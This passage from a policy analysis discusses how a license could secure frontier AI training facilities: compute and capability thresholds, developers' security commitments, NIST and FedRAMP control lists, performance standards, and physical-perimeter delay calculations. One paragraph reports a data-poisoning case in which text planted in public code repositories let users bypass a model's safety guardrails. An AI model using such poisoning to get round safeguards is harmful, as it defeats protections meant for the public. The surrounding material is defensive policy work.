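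A fixed threshold for training compute gets weaker every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations would take only an eighth as much compute in two years, and the new model would escape the rule. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges the problem in a policy proposal that would regulate companies partly by their research spending, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

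Capability is closest to the harm that a regulator wants to prevent, but by the time a test finds a dangerous skill, the developer has already saved many checkpoints under weaker protection. Some models may never be tested. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that developers use internally, gives the example of variants that a small team makes for safety research. Developers also keep versions without the usual safeguards, which would be more useful to a thief than the public product. Thiergart and colleagues let each organization set the capability threshold above which its models need SL5. That is reasonable in a voluntary standard, but in a license it would let the licensee choose its own duties.

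A rule based on possession would apply wherever the weights are held, but it would also need a minimum threshold, set by compute or capability, to exclude a hobbyist with a small model on a laptop. The regulator would also have to decide whether a company that stores encrypted weights without the key possesses them. It probably should count, though at a lower security level, because someone could steal the file from that company and the key from another.

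A workable license would therefore combine the rules. Installed compute would determine what the owner has to build, and possession would determine where the protection applies, so that the backup and the 16 accelerators are covered too. Capability tests could raise the level, but a clean result shouldn't lower it, because the testers may have missed something. The attacker in the sample threat statement is OC4, so the example facility would operate at SL4 from the first checkpoint. A bad enough test result would move it to SL5.

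### Setting the level before construction

That last step requires preparation years in advance. An operator can change passwords and approval rules within weeks, but SL5 also depends on shielded rooms and on chips whose security features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add these on short notice. In the example, the training run passes 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. If the regulator waited until then, or for the later test results, the owner would have to empty a working hall of accelerators to rebuild its walls.

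IAPS recommends introducing a security standard in phases, starting with current best practice and advancing to protection against attacks by states. Phasing suits software and staffing, but the regulator has to announce the final requirements for buildings before design begins, even if they take effect much later.

The task force behind the SL5 draft similarly wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A license could require the owner to show, before construction, how the site would meet that deadline. The owner would pay to prepare the building but avoid the daily burden of running at SL5 until the switch.

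This has two problems. The draft is a first version that its developers expect to change considerably, so an owner who followed it exactly might build the wrong thing. Six months may also be too slow. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, capabilities would nearly triple during the switch.

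A small secure site could cover part of the delay. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, also an author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes government-funded pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. He suggests that they could take in a model found to be dangerous after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a site and concludes that builders could start now with proven technology, if users accept limited connections, fixed software and very restricted entry. Those limits rule out most commercial use. For the example's tenant, though, moving 2 TB of weights to a small secure site would be far quicker than rebuilding a large one. The old copies would have to be destroyed, and training would have to stop.

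### What developers promise

Developers have made their own commitments on securing model weights. A regulator may want to start from these, though they are hard to compare and mostly easy to change.

Anthropic has published the most detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for weights with the release of Claude Opus 4. This "level 3" belongs to Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as SL3. The company's security goals are now in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). Anthropic can revise them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it. The public version omits details that might help an attacker, but employees, the board and a trust that oversees the company can read the full text. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's main safety policy also lets that trust request an outside review of the company's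 risk reports.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or that the company expects to reach, "Critical" capability, even if nobody outside the company will ever use it. Capability rules rarely apply this early. But according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the details of the extra measures are vague or missing. In 2025, Nevo similarly found no commitment to any concrete security measure for OpenAI's models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

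Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event, according to the 2025 version of its framework, which Nevo cited. By RAND's definitions, SL2 doesn't protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. A tenant with the same plan would put the example facility two levels below what the sample threat statement requires.

A license that only required each developer to follow its own policy would therefore set a different standard for each one, and developers could change their own standards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique by the blogger Zvi, argues that Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves the company with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. A regulator would have the same trouble enforcing a security goal that the company can rewrite.

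### What level developers meet

Nobody has published an audit of any developer against RAND's levels. The available estimates come from informed outsiders and don't quite agree. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated flatly that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. It credits Anthropic with two steps toward SL4, which are allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data, though Anthropic limits the data in the network and SL4 requires doing so in hardware.

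Even SL3 may be generous. The same essay describes three lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed information about the unreleased Mythos Preview model, the company accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, and an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The essay doesn't report that anyone copied the weights, and using a model is very different from having its weights. But SL3 should stop people who misuse an insider's access, and the contractor's case suggests that the company's controls on such access were weak.

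If these estimates are about right, requiring SL4 immediately would exclude every leading developer from licensed facilities. A regulator could instead require SL3 now, with an audit, and set a deadline for SL4.

### The objection from open models

Arguably, this protection achieves very little. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A rival can therefore get a comparable model for free by waiting that long. It may also be able to imitate the closed model sooner by distillation, which a facility license would do little to stop.

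The objection is correct for older models. RAND says that guarding copies of a model has no value once its weights are public, and the same is nearly true of a model that open competitors have overtaken. A license should then stop requiring protection for those weights. The facility would still need protection, because the developer will train the next model on the same machines.

Four months matter more for a new model. At the rate the UK government reports, capability at least doubles in that time. The delay also lets defenders repair software before attackers have an equally good tool for finding its flaws. That time matters because *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the usual gap between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. The argument depends on someone using the four months. If a developer sold unrestricted access to everyone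 on the first day, attackers would have the tool anyway, and keeping the weights secret would mainly protect the developer's income.

A comparison of released models also leaves out models that developers keep for internal use, which may be further ahead. Outsiders can't imitate a model they can't query, so the weights of an internal model are a much larger part of what a thief could gain.

Thiergart answers the objection by pointing to the risk of sabotage. She argues that if China has caught up, each side has more reason to damage the other's work, especially once AI systems do much of the research and a short interruption could make a developer fall behind permanently. She acknowledges that the time a developer would need to recover is unknown, and her claim about permanent loss is speculative. But her basic point doesn't depend on that claim, because a free copy of someone else's model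 doesn't help a developer whose own training run has been corrupted.

This reply supports securing the facility, but it doesn't support relying on RAND's levels alone, since RAND designed them to protect against theft. Some sabotage also requires no access to the building. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for training. The text let users bypass the safety guardrails of DeepSeek's R1 model. Guards and shielded rooms would not have prevented this. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed screening, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data from a skilled attacker. A license could require the screening now, but passing it wouldn't prove that the data was clean.

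## Control lists or performance standards: choosing a rulebook

An inspector can't directly check whether the example facility operates at SL4, so the license needs rules that an inspector or a testing team can apply. A drafter can write them in two ways. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure to install, such as a hardware key for every administrator's login. A performance standard specifies the result, such as a login system that nobody can get past with a stolen password alone, and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. American computer security rules have mostly been prescriptive lists, so a drafter would probably start with one of those.

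### How a control list works

The main American list is SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls for federal systems. A control is a specific safeguard that an assessor can check. Revision 5 has more than 1,000 controls and control enhancements (additions that make a control stricter) in 20 families, such as access control, incident response and physical protection.

Nobody applies all of them. SP 800-53B, a companion document from NIST, defines three smaller sets, called baselines. An agency chooses one by judging separately how much harm it would suffer if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Limited harm calls for the low baseline, serious harm for the moderate one, and severe or catastrophic harm for the high one. The worst of the three harms determines the baseline for the whole system. The low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate 287 and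 the high 370, including enhancements.

Frontier model weights would clearly belong in NIST's high baseline, but meeting that baseline doesn't show that a facility could withstand an OC4 operation. NIST's scale measures the harm from a failure, while RAND's measures the strength of the attacker. A system may need the high baseline because an outage would be catastrophic, even if no skilled attacker is interested in it.

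Many controls also contain blanks. SI-2, the control on repairing flaws, requires an organization to install security updates within a period the organization defines. One operator could enter 7 days and another 90, and both would comply. A license that adopted the high baseline without filling in the blanks would let the licensee decide how strict those controls were.

An overlay, such as the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, can fill in these blanks, add or remove controls, and explain how a control applies to unusual equipment. NIST's overlay for scientific supercomputers, SP 800-234, builds on the moderate baseline, which is too low a starting point for a frontier license.

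### FedRAMP and the defense levels

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for use by US agencies and adds controls to NIST's baselines. Schellman, an assessment firm, counts 156 controls in FedRAMP's Revision 5 low baseline, 323 in the moderate and 410 in the high. FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026, and these levels are now Classes B, C and D. A new Class A is for companies that are just starting.

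A license that required Class D would have two problems. FedRAMP cautions that a class shows the depth of the assessment, not the security level of the product. And a provider can get Class D under Revision 5 only if a federal agency sponsors it, so a cluster that trains one company's models and serves no agency could not qualify. The license could instead adopt the Class D controls without requiring the certificate.

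FedRAMP is also replacing Revision 5 with a program called 20x. It will stop accepting new Revision 5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Under 20x, providers demonstrate security capabilities instead of meeting specific requirements. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the measures 20x uses. The training indicator requires a provider to continually review whether its security courses are effective, including courses for people in high-risk roles. FedRAMP links this indicator to more than a dozen SP 800-53 controls but leaves the course content to the provider.

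FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to fill in for the blanks in its Revision 5 baselines, such as the 30 days it had set for SI-2. It now expects providers to choose their own values and compete on quality. That may work when agencies can compare several cloud services and reject the weak ones. It is a poor fit for a frontier license, because the public bears much of the harm from a theft and has no say in the choice of provider, so the regulator would have to set the values itself.

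There is little evidence yet on how 20x performs at the top level, Class D. A pilot for the moderate level opened in November 2025 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, and the first authorizations followed on March 6, 2026, according to FedRAMP. That is quick by government standards, but in July FedRAMP planned only to pilot Class D in late 2026 and to offer it formally in early 2027.

The Department of Defense has its own scale, which builds on FedRAMP and grades cloud services by the information they may hold. The department has merged levels 1 and 3 into the others.

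| Impact level | Information it admits | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | Little beyond FedRAMP's moderate baseline |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled technical data | Extra defense controls; connections through gateways that the department controls |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information; unclassified national security systems | Stronger separation from customers outside the federal government |
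| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Cleared staff, an approved facility and a connection only to classified networks |

The largest step is from level 5 to level 6, which requires changes to the building and staff as well as the network. A private company can't simply apply for level 6 to protect frontier weights, because facility and staff clearances require a government sponsor and the company's weights are not classified. A legislature that wanted level 6 protection for private models would also have to create a way for private companies to obtain those clearances.

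### Where the lists fail on a training cluster

These lists were meant for offices and ordinary data centers. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared SP 800-53 and several other common standards with the design of a frontier training cluster and found six main gaps.

Conventional defenses inspect data as it enters and leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators inside it, at volumes too high for the usual inspection equipment. SP 800-53 requires monitoring at a system's outer boundary and at key internal boundaries. An operator could install firewalls at the entrance, score well on that control, and still be unable to see traffic on the internal network that carries the weights.

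Checkpoints look like ordinary backups, but a thief could run the model from one. The think tank found that existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoint integrity or access. The management plane also gets too little attention, even though a single compromise there can spread across the whole cluster.

Buying hardware is also different because even a very large buyer has limited leverage over the few companies that make frontier accelerators and the network equipment that connects them. Supply-chain controls work best when a customer can demand changes and go elsewhere if the vendor refuses.

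Responding to an intrusion is also more expensive. In an office, security staff can disconnect a suspicious computer at little cost, but disconnecting part of a training cluster may stop the entire run. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per accelerator, stopping the example facility's 100,000 accelerators wastes $200,000 an hour. Staff who only suspect an intruder will be under pressure to wait. A standard that only requires an incident response plan doesn't settle who may stop the run.

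The remaining gap is in physical security, where ordinary data center standards rarely include enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from equipment.

The Foundation for American Innovation considers many of the controls on the existing lists essential and recommends an overlay on NIST's high baseline. The overlay would treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management plane as one of the most sensitive networks. A drafter could adopt both changes now. However, no overlay can supply a device that inspects accelerator traffic at full speed. Where the technology is missing, the license has to require something else that achieves a similar result, such as a strict limit on what leaves the cluster.

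The analysis covers only facilities with one owner and one tenant. The example facility has a building owner, a cloud provider and a developer, so its gaps are probably wider.

### Standards under development

NIST has three relevant projects, and none has produced rules that a license could use. SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's draft on the computing environment, is the furthest along. It is a threat analysis with "basic recommendations," such as requiring human approval before a model goes into production and designing a facility from the start so that checks run continuously. It has no numbered controls and sets no levels. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that established standards for AI data center security don't yet exist.

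They point out that traditional audits capture a system at one moment, but models, data and storage in an AI data center change constantly. They want automatic logging each time someone or something accesses the data. A long list that an assessor checks once a year would miss many of the changes, however good the individual controls were.

Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a revised version since. The draft is voluntary for companies, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) warns that it may become mandatory in practice, because SP 800-53 itself became binding on many companies through federal contracts and FedRAMP. The law firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but assigns most of the measures to data center operators. In the example facility, most of that work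 would go to the cloud provider.

The second project is an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework," which Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) presented at the July 2026 workshop, according to NIST's program. CAISI doesn't appear to have published the text. Judging by its title, the framework might cover the parts of a facility that SP 800-239 omits, such as the building and the staff, which would make it more useful than SP 800-239 to a licensing authority.

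The third is a set of overlays for AI systems, which NIST renamed in October 2026 to follow an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence." NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. So far NIST has released a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. The overlay for developers may eventually help protect weights, but none of the five covers the facility.

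The European standards body ETSI has published a more specific document, TS 104 033, which sets security requirements for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the document prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, and requires support for backup and recovery. Other provisions are only recommendations, including isolation between users who share an accelerator and recovery of training after an attack. A drafter could take several technical controls from the document, but it doesn't cover guards, walls or staff.

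### Security terms in export licenses

The closest American precedent for a license condition comes from export controls on advanced AI chips, which require a license for shipments to many countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a data center version of its validated end user program, which let approved data centers receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and electronic security, network design, supply-chain controls and customers, and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

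Because that program left much to case-by-case judgment, officials could consider a site's location and ownership, but applicants couldn't tell in advance how much security was enough. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more prescriptive and based its cybersecurity requirements for approved companies on FedRAMP's high baseline. It also limited the share of a company's AI computing power that could be placed in any one country outside the closest US allies, which would have reduced the damage if a host government had seized a site.

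The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to a 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq, the promised replacement had not appeared. The rule therefore provided no evidence on whether data centers abroad could meet FedRAMP's high baseline, or whether meeting it would have kept out state hackers.

Since then the government has negotiated terms deal by deal. According to the advisory, the May 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included "strict security and reporting requirements" for a select group of users. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, again subject to security and reporting requirements. These deals show that a government can get security commitments from the owners of very large clusters when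 it controls something they need. But because the detailed terms are not public, outsiders can't judge or copy them, and the next applicant can't prepare for them.

### Performance standards for chemical plants and pipelines

For 16 years the Department of Homeland Security used performance standards to regulate security at chemical plants. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a plant had to report to the department if it held a threshold amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals. The department sorted the high-risk plants into four tiers. All of them had to meet 18 standards, including ones on perimeter security, theft, sabotage, computer security and staff vetting, and the department expected more of plants in the riskier tiers. Each plant wrote its own security plan, and the department approved the plan and inspected the plant.

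Congress had protected the plants' freedom to choose their security measures. The department could reject a plan for failing to meet the standards, but not for including or omitting a particular measure. An inspector who thought a plant needed a fence had to show that the plan would not meet the standards without one.

GAO found that this flexibility took a great deal of staff time. In 2013 it estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review roughly 3,100 waiting plans. In 2015 it reported that nearly half of the plants inspected for compliance were not fully following their approved plans. In 2020 it found that the department hadn't updated its computer security guidance for the program in more than 10 years. Performance standards are supposed to keep pace with technology, but operators and inspectors rely on guidance to interpret them, so somebody has to keep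 that guidance current.

In 2014, Congress tried to speed up the reviews by letting plants in the two lower tiers adopt a prescriptive set of measures that the department had specified. GAO found that only 2 of 2,496 eligible plants had chosen this option by April 2017. Most of the plants had already started or finished the ordinary process, so a fixed list offered them little, and the low uptake is weak evidence that they preferred flexibility.

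The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023, and Congress had not renewed it two years later. Plants kept their fences and cameras, but the department could no longer inspect them or enforce their security plans. A frontier license should therefore rest on permanent authority, since an operator would have little reason to spend heavily on complying with rules that might expire.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) moved from prescriptive to performance-based rules within a year. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the agency ordered pipeline operators to adopt specific measures by fixed deadlines. Operators objected that some of the measures suited office computers but could disrupt the equipment that runs a pipeline, and many asked for exceptions.

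In July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive around four outcomes. Operators had to control access, monitor for attacks, reduce the risk from unpatched systems, and separate their networks so that a pipeline could keep running safely if the office network was compromised. Each operator had to propose its own measures in a plan for TSA to approve. Once approved, the plan bound the operator to specific measures that TSA could inspect for and enforce.

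This arrangement would suit a frontier license, which would cover perhaps dozens of facilities instead of thousands, so the review backlog that overwhelmed the chemical program would be much smaller. But TSA's experience shows that regulators also need to monitor compliance after approval. In 2023 the department's inspector general concluded that TSA needed to track operators' compliance and follow up on it more closely.

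### One requirement written both ways

The example facility's management plane is a good test because it is one of the gaps in the existing lists. The facility has 12,500 servers, each with eight accelerators and its own BMC.

A prescriptive condition might read:

> Administrators may connect to a BMC only from a dedicated workstation, with a hardware security key, over a management network that has no route to the internet or the office network. The licensee must install security updates for BMC firmware within 14 days of their release.

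A performance condition on the same subject might read:

> An attacker who controls one administrator's account must not be able to take over more than 1 percent of the servers before the licensee detects and stops the attack.

| | Prescriptive version | Performance version |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High: the licensee knows what to buy and when it has complied | Lower: the parties may disagree about what counts as control or detection |
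| Adaptability | Poor: the regulator has to amend the rule when attacks or equipment change | Good: the licensee can change its defenses without asking |
| Cost of checking | Low: software can read the firmware version on every BMC | High: skilled people have to attack the system |
| Ease of evasion | The licensee can follow the wording and leave other routes open | The licensee can prepare for the test instead of the attacker |

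The 14-day deadline shows how quickly a fixed number can go out of date. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported that attackers now usually have a confirmed way to exploit a flaw about 10 hours after its discovery. A licensee could meet the deadline and still be exposed for almost two weeks. It would also be compliant if the manufacturer never released an update for a known flaw.

The performance version has a less obvious mistake. One percent of the servers is 125 machines with 1,000 accelerators in total, and 16 accelerators have enough memory for a full copy of the weights. An attacker might therefore need only two servers to steal the model, and the facility would still pass. The 1 percent limit is useful against sabotage, but a performance standard covers only the results its drafter chooses to measure, so theft needs a separate limit, such as a requirement that an attacker obtain no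 readable weights.

Testing is difficult too. Suppose ten specialists attack the facility for six weeks. That is 60 person-weeks, while the OC4 attacker in the sample threat statement has 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks. The test uses about 1 percent of the attacker's labor, so passing it is weak evidence that the facility would survive a real operation. Failing it is much more informative, because it proves that a smaller effort is enough to defeat the facility's security. The regulator can narrow the difference by giving the testers an administrator's account and a map of the network at the start, which saves them months of work.

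A licensee can also prepare specially for a test. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. If a data center knew when a test was scheduled, it could add security staff or postpone risky maintenance for those weeks. Unannounced tests would make this harder, though a few people on site must know about a test so that nobody calls the police or shuts down a training run.

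### Fixed minimums with tested outcomes

Neither version is good enough alone. A better condition would fix a few measures that any sensible design needs, and test the result of the whole:

- **Minimum measures:** The licensee must use the separate management network, dedicated workstations and hardware keys at all times. Within 24 hours of learning of a serious BMC flaw, it must install an update or disconnect the affected BMCs from the management network.
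- **Tested outcome:** A team that starts with one administrator's account and a map of the network must not be able to obtain readable weights, or take over more than 125 servers, before the licensee stops it.
- **Substitutes:** The licensee may replace a minimum measure only if the regulator agrees in writing that the substitute is at least as strong.

The 24-hour rule is demanding but shouldn't stop training. Servers can usually keep running while their BMCs are disconnected, although administrators lose a convenient way to restart the servers. The rule also covers flaws that don't have an update yet.

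The regulator should enforce the two parts differently. A missing minimum measure is easy to prove and entirely within the licensee's control, so the regulator can fine the licensee at once. After a failed test, the regulator should normally require repairs and a retest by a set date. If every failed test brought a fine, licensees would want lenient testers and would have little reason to report weaknesses they found themselves. Repeated failures should eventually put the license at risk.

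The statute has to allow this combination. If a legislature copied the restriction from the chemical program, the regulator couldn't refuse a plan merely because it lacked a separate management network, so the minimum measures would be unenforceable.

The minimums could also grow into another long list. RAND cautions that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. That concern is weaker here because small firms don't build 200 MW clusters, but a long list would still take staff time away from finding real weaknesses. A measure should be a fixed minimum only if it is easy to check and leaving it out would be a mistake at almost any facility. The licensee can put everything else in a plan for the regulator to approve, as pipeline operators do with TSA.

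The plan will change often, and FedRAMP's 2026 rules offer a practical way to handle changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes three categories of significant change. Routine recurring changes need no notice. For adaptive changes, which introduce no substantial new risk, the provider gives notice within 10 business days of finishing. Transformative changes could alter the earlier judgment of risk, so the provider gives notice 30 business days before starting and sends final plans 10 business days before starting. In the example facility, replacing failed accelerators would be routine, as it happens every day. New management software for all 12,500 servers would be transformative. The license should require the regulator's approval for such a change, as well as notice, because a mistake could expose the whole cluster.

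A license that refers to an outside standard should name the edition and say who decides when to adopt a new one. If the Diffusion Rule had survived, its reference to FedRAMP's high baseline would now point to a level with a new name, fewer fixed values and a closing date for new applicants. Adopting every new edition automatically would also be risky, because an outside body could then weaken the license without any decision by the regulator.

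## Perimeter, building access and SCIF construction

Combining fixed minimums with a tested outcome also suits the building. The minimums are the layers of protection between the public road and the racks, and the test is whether guards or police can reach intruders before the intruders reach the machines.

Someone drafting a license will find few existing rules to copy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, calls for a federal baseline for the physical security of AI data centers because the United States has no general one. Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) is a foundation for detailed guidance that the association's advisory board has yet to write. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024), is more useful because it sorts the spaces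 in a data center into protection classes, as does its European counterpart, *EN 50600-2-5:2021* (2021). A license could assign a class to each space, though neither standard is specific to frontier AI.

### Layers from the road to the rack

GCSB's *Facilities*, guidance from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, lists the usual security layers as site, building, room, rack and approved container. The example facility could have the five layers below. The times are invented and are for a trained group with tools.

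| Layer | What a license could require | Seconds to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Barriers that stop vehicles well short of the building; a fence with sensors and cameras | 10 |
| Building entrance | Guards, identity checks and reinforced doors | 60 |
| Mantrap | Two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time | 90 |
| Machine hall | Solid walls from true floor to true ceiling, alarmed doors, bars across large ducts | 120 |
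| Cage and rack | Locks, and a record of who opened each one and why | 60 |

The fence causes almost no delay and mainly serves to raise the alarm. The vehicle barriers protect by keeping any explosion at a distance, since a blast weakens quickly as it spreads. An owner can't easily add distance later. In its handbook on physical protection, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that owners consider buying more land than they first need, in case the rules on standoff distance become stricter.

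Fences do not stop people who have a badge, and 940 of the 1,000 badge holders in the example have no reason to log in to the machines. Electricians, cleaners and vendor technicians who enter a hall should have an escort who understands the work well enough to notice when something is wrong. The license should also cover keys. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires Australian agencies to control the keys to server rooms and never to leave those rooms unsecured.

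The weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, so phones, cameras and personal storage should stay in lockers outside the mantrap, and guards should search people both entering and leaving. Data center operators often return failed drives to the manufacturer under warranty. A frontier license should forbid this for any drive that may have held weights, and require the licensee to register each drive and destroy it on site.

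### Testing whether help arrives in time

Nuclear security engineers judge the layers together, by whether they delay an intruder for longer than guards take to respond. Only barriers after the first alarm count toward that delay, because guards can't start moving until someone notices the intruder.

In the example, sensors raise the alarm as soon as the intruders touch the fence, so all five barriers count:

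10 + 60 + 90 + 120 + 60 = 340 seconds

If the guards need 60 seconds to check the alarm on camera and an armed police unit needs another 360 to reach the hall, the response takes 420 seconds, which is 80 seconds too slow for this design. A saboteur could start wrecking machines immediately, although a thief would still have to get out.

The owner could fix this in at least three ways:

- Raise the alarm earlier, with a second line of sensors 250 meters outside the fence. At 3 meters a second, intruders on foot would take 83 seconds to cross that ground. Vehicle barriers would have to be out there too, or the intruders could drive.
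- Strengthen the hall's walls and doors so that they hold for 220 seconds instead of 120.
- Station armed guards on the site, which cuts the response to 300 seconds.

All three designs pass on paper, but some tolerate a missed alarm better than others. The IAEA calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that a sensor notices an intruder by the probability that the operator assesses the alarm correctly. If both are 90 percent, each line of sensors detects 81 percent of intruders. The building entrance also has sensors, and some designs leave enough time to respond to an alarm there.

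| Design | Delay after first alarm | Response | Margin | Alarms early enough to help | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 340 s | 420 s | −80 s | None | 0% |
| Outer sensors | 423 s | 420 s | +3 s | Outer line only | 81% |
| Stronger hall | 440 s | 420 s | +20 s | Fence and building entrance | 96% |
| Guards on site | 340 s | 300 s | +40 s | Fence and building entrance | 96% |

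The 96 percent figure assumes that the two lines of sensors fail independently, which is optimistic if the same tired operator assesses both alarms. Even with that assumption, the outer sensors are clearly the weakest remedy. Wildlife and weather also cause nuisance alarms outdoors, and operators who see many of these may start to ignore alarms.

A margin of 3 seconds would disappear if one gate stuck. Tsvetkov proposes assessing nuclear sites by simulation and treats the times as uncertain. He finds the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves responders enough time, then calculates how likely they are to arrive too late after it. In the last two designs, that point is the building entrance.

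Suppose the stronger hall has a large air duct running straight in from the cooling yard, with bars that hold for 45 seconds. Intruders who used the duct would face only the fence, the bars and the cage, a total delay of 115 seconds, however strong the hall door was. Even guards on site would arrive too late. The IAEA uses the term "balanced protection" for a design in which an intruder meets comparably effective measures on every route.

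Guards do help on every route, but they are a permanent commitment. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people, so four posts take at least 17. A license condition could leave the choice to the owner:

> On every route to the racks, the barriers after the first alarm must delay an intruder for at least 60 seconds longer than the slowest response took in the past year's unannounced drills. This must remain true even if the first line of sensors fails.

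None of the three remedies meets this condition alone. The stronger hall and the on-site guards together give a margin of 140 seconds, or 130 if the fence sensors miss, provided the owner also fixes the duct.

### Power, cooling and the systems that control them

Transformers, generators and cooling units mostly stand outdoors, where they have the fewest layers of protection. In the example, an intruder only has to pass the fence to reach the cooling yard, which takes 10 seconds, while the response takes 420 seconds. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown or launched homemade explosives at such equipment. Walls and cages around the yard would help a little, but not against drones like those that hit the Gulf data centers.

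Since barriers can't protect this equipment for long, the license should require that the facility can keep running after losing some of it. Spare units should be kept apart, because the IAEA notes that redundant equipment without segregation may improve safety but not security. If two pump houses stood on opposite sides of the building and each could carry the full load, a saboteur would have to disable both.

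According to the American Security Project, the industrial control systems for the pumps, power distribution and fire suppression come from a few vendors with opaque supply chains. US government red teams have repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in such systems. The control rooms for these systems need the same locks, alarms and escorts as the machine hall. Staff should also be able to run the pumps by hand when they no longer trust the control systems, and temperature cutoffs should work without software.

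An attack on the cluster could also endanger the grid. The American Security Project warns that attackers who controlled the scheduling of computing work could make one facility's demand jump or drop by more than 100 MW, which is half of the example's supply. A license could limit how fast the load may change and require the owner to enforce the limit with equipment that the scheduler can't override.

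A facility license can't secure the local substation and waterworks, because they belong to other companies and have other regulators. It can require the facility to store enough power and cooling water on site to save a last checkpoint and complete an orderly shutdown. Locks, cameras and alarms need their own backup power so that an intruder can't get in by cutting the main supply.

### How the US government accredits a SCIF

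A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a space the US government has accredited for highly classified intelligence. Most SCIFs look like ordinary offices except for their unusual locks, heavy doors and lack of personal electronics, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), sets uniform requirements for them.

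Accreditation goes roughly as follows:

1. A government agency sponsors the project. For the US Navy, NAVFAC (2022), the service's construction command, explains that the approving office must certify a clear operational need and confirm that no existing SCIF could meet it.
2. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers matters such as identity checks, searches and the citizenship of the workers. The government's accrediting official has to approve it before anyone awards the building contract.
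3. Architects design the space to the technical specifications, and the official approves the design before work starts. The official may accept an unusual method that is at least as strong as the standard one.
4. During construction, the site security manager inspects the work and reports violations to the official within three business days.
5. The manager records the finished space in a fixed facility checklist and submits it with the operating procedures, the emergency plan and any requests for waivers.
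6. The official or a deputy inspects the space, and the agency issues a letter of accreditation that lists the permitted uses and any waivers.
7. The agency re-evaluates the SCIF periodically. It must accredit the space again after major modifications, or if the threat or the sensitivity of the work changes.

Steps 2 to 4 come from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), and most of the last three from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010).

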